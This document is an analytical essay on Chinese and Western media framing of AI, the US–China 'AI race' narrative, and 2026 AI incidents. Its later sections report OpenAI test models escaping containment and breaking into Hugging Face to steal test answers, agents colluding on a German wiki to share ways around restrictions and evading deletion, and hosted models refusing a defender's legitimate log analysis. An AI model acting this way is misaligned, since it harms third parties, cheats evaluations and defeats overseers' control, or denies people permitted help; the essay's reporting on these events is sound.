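On 25 June 2026, People's Daily Online accused American institutions, companies and politicians of trying to "smear China's AI industry". The article has all the parts of a frame in Entman's sense. It presents false stories about China as the problem, Washington's wish to stay dominant as the cause, and cooperation as the remedy.

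The first example in the People's Daily Online article is a campaign by a group called Build American AI. According to the article, the American journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed that the group had hired a marketing firm, which used social media influencers to praise American AI and portray Chinese AI as a threat. The article then groups this campaign with quite different things: warnings of a "China Shock 2.0" from Western media and think tanks, Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies obtained its data illegally, and a bill in Congress to restrict research cooperation. The word "smear" is fair for the paid influencer campaign, but Anthropic's accusation could be true.

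A *People's Daily* commentary on 1 June said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain", Tian reported. It blamed "some people" in the United States for seeing AI as a zero-sum contest, and objected to American limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. It also called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries.

The phrase "AI iron curtain" spread among Chinese state media and officials. On 14 July, a *People's Daily* article under the byline Huan Yu Ping (2026) asserted that all sides at a UN meeting in Geneva had broadly rejected an AI iron curtain. That month, China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, noted that Chinese state media increasingly presented open models as the answer to an AI iron curtain. By the end of September, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had used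 the phrase in a *Newsweek* interview, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

In the West, "iron curtain" usually brings to mind the border that communist governments closed during the cold war. In the Chinese version, the United States puts up the barrier. This is partly true, since Washington restricts exports of advanced chips, but the phrase leaves out China's own barriers, including the blocking of Google and many foreign news sites by Chinese authorities.

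The first *People's Daily* piece blames "some people" and the second blames "certain countries", but most readers will know that both mean the United States. The vague wording lets the newspaper criticize American policy without attacking President Trump, who had agreed with Xi in May to start a dialogue on AI. Huan Yu Ping also takes the dangers of AI seriously, citing a UN scientific panel's warning about rapid, unregulated deployment.

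Articles in English can be blunter. In July, Science and Technology Daily (2026) answered Brian Mast, a Republican congressman who had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". It replied that the United States was acting more and more like the villain. It cited American limits on foreign access to new models, the National Security Agency's reported use of an Anthropic model for cyberattacks, and reports that the American military had used xAI's Grok in strikes on about 2,000 targets. The article presents the danger as what the American government does with AI, rather than AI that escapes control.

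Much of this evidence comes from Western journalists. Science and Technology Daily cites the *Financial Times* and *Foreign Policy*, and Gao and Huang cite Axios and Bloomberg. American reporters can't draw on Chinese newspapers in the same way. The mainland press publishes very little criticism of how the Chinese state uses AI, so they have to work largely from outside China. Each side therefore gets a distorted picture of the other.

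Gao and Huang also show how the charge of bias can undermine safety warnings. They discuss a Reuters report from August 2026, in which the American firm Frontier Security alleged that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could bypass safeguards and reach information outside its test. The *Global Times* article treats the report as part of a campaign to scare companies away from Chinese models. It has evidence that some people in Washington wanted such a campaign, since Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had publicly recommended that agencies issue guidance that creates "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). But that doesn't show that Reuters or Frontier Security took part, or that the finding was wrong. If the finding was right, Chinese users would need to know about it just as much as American users would.

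Chinese commentary on this subject varies. In Sinification's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), a selection of Chinese writing from July, Huang Ping distinguishes China's success in the mass market from American leadership at the frontier, while Zhu Songchun worries that China depends on concepts defined by Americans.

### European coverage of both countries

There is little evidence on how European media portray Chinese and American AI. Four of the twelve countries in *News Media Sentiment Toward Chinese AI* are in the European Union: Italy, Greece, Portugal and Romania. The overall result, that adding China changes little, gives no sign that media in these four countries are unusually hostile to Chinese AI. The Spanish newspapers that reported on OpenAI and Meta holding back products worried about depending on American companies, a different concern from losing a race to China.

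Chinese media make use of that worry. Lingua Sinica reports that in July 2026 the official China News Service used a commentary from Focus+, apparently part of the German magazine *Focus*, to argue that Chinese models gave Europe "another development path" besides relying on American AI or waiting for its own. It also cited a report by a network of European think tanks as support for pragmatic cooperation with China, but the report was more cautious and concluded that distrust of Chinese technology "will stay".

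## Who spreads the story of an AI race, and does it fit the facts?

American technology companies, investors and officials have probably done the most to spread the story of an AI race with China. American and Chinese companies do compete for customers, and both countries' militaries want an advantage from AI. But there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. A race to superintelligence would be the most dangerous kind, because each side would have a reason to skip safety work.

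Race talk also seems to have been a small part of AI news, at least until 2020, when the best count ends.

### How common is the race frame?

CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters and two specialist outlets, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, for a "competition" frame, which presents AI development as a race between two or more actors. These actors can be companies as well as countries. The number of articles with this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

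CSET also found that most writers used the race frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to call for change or criticized the frame itself. This was more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people most often associated with calls for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

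The follow-up was much larger. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others:

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
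| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition, or the race frame, was the most common of the four frames, but it was still rare. More than 95 percent of AI articles had no identifiable frame, and many of these were plain financial reporting.

The true share was probably higher than 1.3 percent. The software counted an article only if a term such as "arms race" or "battle" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would miss a sentence like "America cannot let China pull ahead in artificial intelligence."

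On the other hand, many of the articles it did count probably had nothing to do with China. Three press release distributors, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 percent, and a company that writes about competition in a press release usually means competition with other companies. Google was the organization mentioned most often in these articles.

The race frame is much more common in American newspapers' coverage of Chinese technology. This fits with the CSET figures, because most AI news isn't about China. Readers who follow news about China are likely to see the race story much more often than readers who follow AI through product launches and stock prices.

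No one seems to have extended the CSET count past 2020. Nguyen and Hekman studied coverage of the AI race, so their results can't show what share of all AI news the race makes up. The closest thing to a later count is *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint that uses a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. It traces how each side describes the other, but isn't specifically about AI.

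A new count would also have to separate people who tell the race story from people who criticize it. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* and the Bennett School's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) both challenge the story, but a simple keyword search would count them as examples of it.

### Who promotes the story?

The fullest account of the story's origins is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which Yiling Liu wrote for Transformer in spring 2026. It largely summarizes *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Hashim edits Transformer, so the article is not independent support for the paper. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the paper as unpublished and dated 28 April 2026.

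Liu discloses a second connection. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Liu names among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. The foundation also funded CSET. Liu is criticizing the magazine's own funder, which makes that part of the article more credible.

Liu dates the story of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set its goal of AI leadership by 2030. American companies soon began citing China when they sought government money or opposed regulation. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later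 concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technology such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors".

In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, took up the same theme and asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

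CSET's counts support part of this account, since the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon were the main American sources of calls to action. But they don't show that race talk in general began in 2017, because the competition frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments used the frame most to call for action. Rendall and colleagues quote a narrower claim by Ó hÉigeartaigh that is easier to defend. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and through it to lasting world dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

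Journalists spread the story too, though Liu says little about them. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of 62 publications by He and Heeks, traces the term "AI cold war" to an October 2018 *Wired* article. CSET's examples of arms race headlines come from *Wired*, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. Nobody has measured how much of this language reporters took from companies and officials, and how much they came up with themselves.

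### One story, opposite policies

Liu's strongest evidence that the race story serves its tellers is the range of policies it has supported:

| Policy | Who argued for it | How the race comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" |
| Sell American chips widely | Nvidia, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser | America wins if the world runs on American technology |
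| Reject SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing | A campaign website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| Spend more on military AI | Palantir and Scale AI | The country that adopts AI fastest will win wars |
| Loosen copyright limits on training data | OpenAI | American AI must beat Chinese AI |

In May 2025 Sacks said chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were needed "to win the AI race", according to RealClearWorld's *The Real AI Race* (2025). That July the administration published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that national security experts were soon angry with the same administration for resuming sales of some Nvidia chips to China itself.

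People in American policy debates also describe China's AI regulation in opposite ways. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines American AI hearings from 2023 and 2024. At one of them, Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, used China as an example of too much regulation and warned against copying its state-driven rules. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke complain that American policymakers also hear that China hardly intends to regulate AI, so American rules would only hold America back. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but both support the case for fewer rules for American companies.

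The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found earlier that industry and security officials were using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win government support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds the same logic in China. The European Union is also susceptible to it, since the European Commission's 2025 AI plan promises to make Europe a "global leader".

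None of this shows that the race story is false. People who agree that there is a race can disagree about whether selling chips helps win it. Companies can also profit from warnings that are true, as smoke alarm makers do from warnings about fire. The motives of American companies are a reason to check the story against what China is doing.

### Is China racing?

Whether the story of an AI race fits the facts depends on what the prize is. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which it compares to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is a third possible prize, and the evidence differs for each.

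**Markets.** China is clearly competing for AI customers. Chinese companies sell "good enough" models at low prices, Tan and Li reported in the *Washington Post* in June 2026 (*In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*). Zixuan Li, an executive at Zhipu, compared American models to Rolls-Royces and Chinese ones to Mercedes. A government-backed project in Singapore had chosen Alibaba's Qwen, and Saudi Arabia was working with ByteDance and Huawei. The Chinese state helps companies find foreign customers. Researchers at two state-affiliated think tanks described the aim as challenging "the West's long-standing dominance over rule-setting" in digital technology.

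"Race" is a poor word for the AI market. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Several AI companies can do well at once, and customers can switch between them. Tan and Li describe a financial company in Singapore that built its AI on Chinese models, then discarded that work and started again with Claude after Anthropic released a new feature.

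The race story is also fairly accurate about military advantage. According to He and Heeks, China's military is moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts regard AI as "a focal point in major power competition". In its 2023 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises "decisive superiority on the battlefield". The Chinese government condemns talk of a "new cold war" as a smear, so its public statements are a poor guide to its military plans.

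It is much harder to say who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, so the two sides may reach very different conclusions about the balance of power. Governments have made large mistakes even about things that could be counted. According to a source in He and Heeks's review, American officials during the Cold War based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

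The claim that China is racing is weakest for superintelligence. Liu writes that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like a turning point in history. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that there was no sign of major state investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort.

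Funding figures support the same conclusion, although Liu's comparison is not the best one. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba, a much larger Chinese company, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. That is still far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centers. Tan and Li write that the Chinese government has put "hundreds of billions" into companies like Zhipu, but they give neither a currency nor a breakdown, and the figure is hard to reconcile with what Zhipu has raised.

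There are four main arguments on the other side:

- **The 2030 goal.** *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) describes the State Council's aim as making China "the world leader in A.I. technology". This shows that China wants to lead, but the goal covers the whole field of AI and is older than ChatGPT. Liu's version is the milder "a world leader".
- **Military AI.** It shows that China wants better weapons. Drones and targeting software don't require superintelligence, and a country can pursue them without pursuing it.
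- **Companies that say they want AGI.** Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have similar ambitions. This is good evidence about the companies and weaker evidence about the government.
- **Progress in 2026.** In June Zhipu's chief scientist suggested that its GLM model could match Anthropic's Fable 5 by the end of the year. Progress like this shows that Chinese companies could take part in a race, but not that the state has decided to run one. Still, a government with strong laboratories can change its mind quickly.

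The most serious problem with the evidence is that it doesn't show why China is holding back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, China's restraint may be partly due to American export controls and could end once China has enough chips. If Chinese leaders simply don't believe in superintelligence, their restraint could end if new results in AI change their minds.

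Critics also apply the same test to both countries. Like China, the United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the real race to AGI is among American companies. Unlike the Chinese government, though, the US government says it is racing.

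### The case for the race frame

Supporters of the race frame have a serious argument, which Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". It holds that AI will soon do AI research itself, which will speed up progress and make a small lead grow until nobody can close it. The leader would then use its AI to design weapons and defenses good enough to disarm its rivals, perhaps even nuclear ones, with little harm to itself. Marc Andreessen has expressed this fear, saying that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

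A simple calculation shows why faster progress would matter so much. Suppose that AI capability, measured on some scale, doubles at regular intervals. The leader's advantage is then:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

With a lead of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to one month, the same six months would make it 64 times as capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this kind of argument in 2024 when he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". (He later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers, so he also gains if people believe him.)

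The argument is weaker if the follower can copy, steal or rediscover the leader's methods within a month, because the same formula then gives a lead of one month and an advantage of only a factor of two. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is evidence against a durable lead so far, but it doesn't refute the dominance doctrine, which is about a period that may not have started. Whether the doctrine is right depends mainly on whether secrets will leak more slowly than AI improves.

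Aschenbrenner also thinks that racing could make AI safer. He writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," and that the United States could use part of that lead to make sure its systems do what their operators intend. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI. So some supporters of racing do want coordination, but later and on American terms.

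Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes too much. It would require China to accept defeat without attacking first, and the American government to care enough about safety to give up part of its lead. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration and warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

Several American companies share the lead over China, and they are also trying to beat each other. In a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks the superpowers really are racing, counts the contest among companies as a second race. If OpenAI were six months ahead of every Chinese company but only two weeks ahead of Anthropic, it would not feel that it had six months to spend on safety. Making the American companies slow down together would take the kind of regulation that talk of a race has often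 helped to defeat.

The race frame is easier to defend as a warning about markets and standards. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that badly explained export controls are driving other countries from American technology towards China's. This could be true even if no one ever builds superintelligence. But the argument does not support cutting safety tests, since foreign customers presumably want products that work.

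### Could the story make itself true?

The main objection to the race frame is that it could create the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues write that China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race reduces precautions and cooperation whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Game theorists have modeled how fear of a rival can lead both sides to take fewer precautions.

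The central disagreement is over whether China would race even if the United States held back, as many supporters of racing argue. If they are right, American restraint would only give China the lead. If China mostly reacts to what the United States does, restraint could keep both countries out of a contest that, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, can leave both sides "worse off in absolute terms". American companies have been openly pursuing AGI for years, and the Chinese government has still not made it a national priority. This is some evidence that China would not race regardless, though its shortage of chips makes that evidence weaker.

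There is little direct evidence that race talk has changed Chinese policy, and the best example is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American AI plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is plausible, because they would have to explain why China should be careful when its rival had promised to win.

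The preprint on American and Chinese documents found that the rivalry took shape "sequentially rather than simultaneously". This is consistent with one side reacting to the other, but the order alone doesn't prove it, and the documents cover the whole relationship rather than AI specifically.

The race story's effect on China is also hard to separate from the effect of American policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls push China to look for leverage and China's responses lead to more controls. Chinese officials probably care more about losing access to chips than about American headlines. But the race story helped justify the controls, so it may have affected China through them even if no one in Beijing believed it.

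If China began racing for superintelligence, the state would probably pool advanced chips for one project, and laboratories would probably become much more secretive. Liu found no concerted move to centralize computing power as of spring 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

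## How did the two presses report the same AI incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into another American company, Hugging Face. Chinese, American and European outlets mostly agreed on the basic facts but drew different lessons. Chinese outlets put more emphasis on the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyze the attack, and on the case for open AI models. American and European outlets worried more about whether companies can contain their models. Outlets on both sides carried calls for better safeguards and international cooperation.

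Bias may be one reason Chinese media write so much about American failures. Another possible reason is that American AI companies publish more about what goes wrong than Chinese ones do, so reporters everywhere have mostly American failures to write about.

### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an AI system that worked without human direction. The company didn't yet know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers.

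Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers. Hugging Face concluded only that defenders should have such a model ready before an attack, and added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

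### How the story developed

On 20 July Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had received even more attention than the attack. At that point, no one outside OpenAI knew who was responsible for the attack.

After OpenAI's admission, some outlets focused on American models' failure to help. Reuters reporters Soni and Singh began with the fear that American safeguards could drive customers to Chinese rivals. Other outlets focused on the escape, as in The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) and the Associated Press story *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported how long OpenAI took to come forward, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

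The *South China Morning Post* ran a news report by Xinmei Shen (2026), *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. Six days later it published an opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, by Wei (2026), a former correspondent for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

On the mainland, Xinhua's *新闻分析丨美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026) asked in its title how a Chinese model had come to the rescue after an American AI test went out of control. The English *Global Times* published a report the same day by Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*. *Beijing Review*, an outward-facing state weekly, followed in August with Yang (2026), *Who's watching the machines?*

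The table sorts these nine articles by Entman's four functions. The articles illustrate the range of coverage but are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each view was. A dash marks a function left unclassified.

| Article | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and Singh, Reuters, 22 July | US safeguards block defenders and help Chinese rivals | Models can't tell defenders from attackers | Defenders are at an unfair disadvantage | Controlled access for defenders, keeping the safeguards |
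| Xinmei Shen, *South China Morning Post*, 22 July | OpenAI's models attacked a company | The models were trying to cheat on a test | — | — |
| The Economist, 22 July | AI is getting harder to contain | AI now beats people at cybersecurity tasks | The most worrying mishap yet | — |
| Ortutay and colleagues, Associated Press, 23 July | AI broke free of human control | Too little testing and containment | A "warning shot" | Better testing, more US–China dialogue |
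| *Wall Street Journal*, late July, via Tom's Hardware | AI agents were loose on the internet for days | OpenAI's slow response | — | — |
| Xinhua, 23 July | An American AI test went out of control | Relaxed safeguards in the test, blunt ones on other models | Chinese models proved their worth | Stronger cyber defense, ethics built into models |
| Chen and colleagues, *Global Times*, 23 July | American AI failed a defender | America's "closed approach" to AI | Washington is prejudiced against Chinese AI | Openness, US–China cooperation |
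| Wei, *South China Morning Post* opinion, 28 July | AI is outpacing governance | Rigid security rules on closed models | Washington's distrust of Chinese models is ironic | Cooperation between countries |
| Yang, *Beijing Review*, 3 August | Few rules govern powerful AI | Speed before safety, and divided regulation | The industry has its priorities wrong | Security first, global governance |

### Who got the blame?

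American and British reporters published the most damaging details about OpenAI, which also reached Chinese readers. The Shanghai news site Guancha relayed a Reuters investigation of 24 July in *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026). According to Reuters, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs only on 18 or 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on 20 July. OpenAI said in its statement that its security team discovered the activity internally, but didn't say when. A spokesperson told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. Although Guancha's headline credits a Chinese AI with the rescue, the article ends with an American researcher's demand for government regulation.

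Critics complained that OpenAI had too few safeguards in its test and that other American companies had too many on their products. Both complaints can be true. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found it ironic that an American model had too many guardrails to help an American victim, even though the United States lags many countries in regulating AI. Long, in *震惊硅谷！OpenAI模型“失控越狱”，入侵HuggingFace“抄答案”，智谱GLM 5.2临危救场* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, wondered whether American guardrails protect users or hold back defenders, which is much the same question Reuters asked.

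The most striking agreement is between Reuters and *Science and Technology Daily*. In *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”* (Cui, 2026), a researcher at a Chinese institute said that crude safeguards can backfire and that better ones would recognize who is asking and why. An American analyst told Reuters that AI companies should replace one-size-fits-all refusals with controlled access. The two remedies are very similar, and both keep safeguards in place.

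The *Global Times* and Wei both argued that the incident counted in favor of open models over closed ones. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue agreed, writing that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Delangue had an interest in this conclusion because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Chinese state media had an interest in it too.

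The argument is only partly convincing. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers did help Hugging Face, because it avoided refusals and kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. But a company that knows its customers could also lift some restrictions for trusted defenders, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that does this. Attackers can use open models too, and a security researcher warned in the Reuters article that these models are becoming more powerful but lack guardrails. Xinhua's article included one of the main objections to its own theme, quoting an Oxford researcher who said that users can strip the safety features out of publicly released models, which makes the risks harder to control.

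**Weak governance.** *Beijing Review* spread the blame most widely. Yang starts with the Hugging Face attack, then discusses a reported American use of AI in a military strike in Venezuela, the military exemption in the EU's AI Act, and drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Yang criticizes the industry for putting speed before safety but gives no Chinese example.

The same incidents have also supported opposite policies. A *New York Times* article, summarized in Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, reported that the incidents made Americans more anxious and prompted more discussion of slowing AI development or building ways to shut systems down. In China, the incidents strengthened the argument that open models are a useful defense against unsafe technology.

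### "Rogue" and "out of control"

Several American headlines called the models "rogue". A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* objected that the word moved the blame from the company to the model. Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had run amok. OpenAI didn't use "rogue" in its statement. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, which sounds more like overzealousness than rebellion.

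Chinese headlines used *shikong* ("out of control"), which can also make the machine sound like the culprit. But one of the experts in Cui's article explains that the model had no malice or sense of right and wrong, and that its motive came from the task people gave it.

Xinhua used *shikong* ("loss of control") in its headline on 23 July, within a week of the Shanghai conference where Xi Jinping had used the word about AI. Until then, Chinese readers had mostly encountered loss of control as an abstract warning. This was a real case with a named company and a victim, though both were American.

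### Did a Chinese model stop the attack?

The evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) compares Xinhua's account with a later timeline from Hugging Face. According to the timeline, the company's security staff cut off the attacker's access and then used GLM-5.2 to find out what the attacker had done. OpenAI's statement also credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with stopping the activity.

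Xinhua wrote that Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and "finally resolved the crisis". *Beijing Review* went further, claiming that "Chinese AI security technology" had "neutralized" the incident. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model, and Hugging Face used it to read logs.

Western outlets made similar mistakes, though. Reuters wrote that Hugging Face had used the model "to rein in a rogue agent", and the *Global Times* put almost the same phrase in its headline the next day. *Fortune* wrote that the company had used the model to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own monitoring had already detected it. Tom's Hardware credited the model with helping to end the attack. Both *South China Morning Post* headlines also exaggerate, but the text of Wei's article describes the model's role fairly accurately, as does Cui's article in *Science and Technology Daily*, despite the word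 "rescue" in its title.

Any editor would find it hard to resist a story about a Chinese model saving an American company from American AI, and that probably explains the mistake as much as national pride does. But state media had an extra reason to keep telling the story that way, and *Beijing Review* was still doing so almost two weeks after OpenAI's statement.

Reuters, Xinhua, the *Global Times* and *Beijing Review* all left out Hugging Face's sentence about not opposing safety measures. Reuters partly made up for this by quoting an analyst with a similar view, but readers of the *Global Times* had little reason to suspect that Hugging Face, the victim, rejected the broader attack on American safeguards.

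### What Chinese and foreign readers of the same paper got

On 22 July a *Global Times* columnist, writing in Chinese, compared the attack to the *Terminator* films, mocked OpenAI for using its admission to advertise its products, and presented the affair as an answer to an OpenAI executive who had recently criticized Chinese open models. The paper's English report, published a day later, relied heavily on Reuters, Politico and Axios. The *Global Times* again complained about American prejudice, but it ended the report with a Shanghai scholar's call for China and the United States to work together on "risk monitoring and security response".

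Here the Chinese version was more combative. Lupano found the reverse in *People's Daily*'s coverage of DeepSeek. Comparing one column with one news report can't show which pattern is more common, and columns are usually more combative than reports in any language.

The Chinese press also made calls for cooperation to readers at home. In the Chinese-language Xinhua essay *随笔丨从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道*, Sun (2026) argued that no country can protect itself alone and that AI developers should build risk warnings and emergency plans into their research. Sun also argued that no single technical approach should set the standards for everyone, which in this context is an argument against American dominance. Experts in the American story, from the Associated Press, also wanted more dialogue between the United States and China, but without that condition. The author Nate Soares said in the story that stopping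 AI from getting smarter would probably require global collaboration.

### The German programmers' site

On 17 September 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, warned on WeChat about another incident involving OpenAI. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported the warning in English the same day. A group of OpenAI's agents working on test tasks had reportedly taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June. They used it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions, and posted more than 10,000 messages. When the site's administrators deleted pages, some agents made backups and others posted new addresses.

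The ministry framed the problem quite differently from Xinhua's July coverage. Its concern was that agents can teach each other, so a trick one discovers soon becomes available to all. It blamed a widening gap between the technology and its safeguards. It also criticized the companies involved, which had reportedly noticed the activity within weeks but gave no prompt public warning. Similar activity then appeared on another foreign site. The ministry recommended limiting what agents may do, stopping any that act without permission, and keeping the records.

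The *Global Times* report of this warning offers no Chinese solution and doesn't argue for open models, so it is hard to read as an advertisement for Chinese AI. The ministry looks for foreign threats as part of its job, so it has a reason to emphasize the dangers of American technology, but its advice would apply equally to Chinese agents. An earlier *Global Times* article reported that in March Chinese authorities had also warned government agencies that OpenClaw, an open-source project, could leak information. So officials are less enthusiastic about openness when Chinese data are at risk.

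### Why were the failures American?

Reporters can't cover failures they don't know about. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies in the two countries. It found that 60 percent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks involving their products, services or customers. The American Security Project is an advocacy body, and the program behind the review aims for the "open world", led by the United States, to win the AI race, so the organization had a reason to welcome this result. What counts as "detailed" is also a matter of judgment, but a strict definition alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 60 percent and zero.

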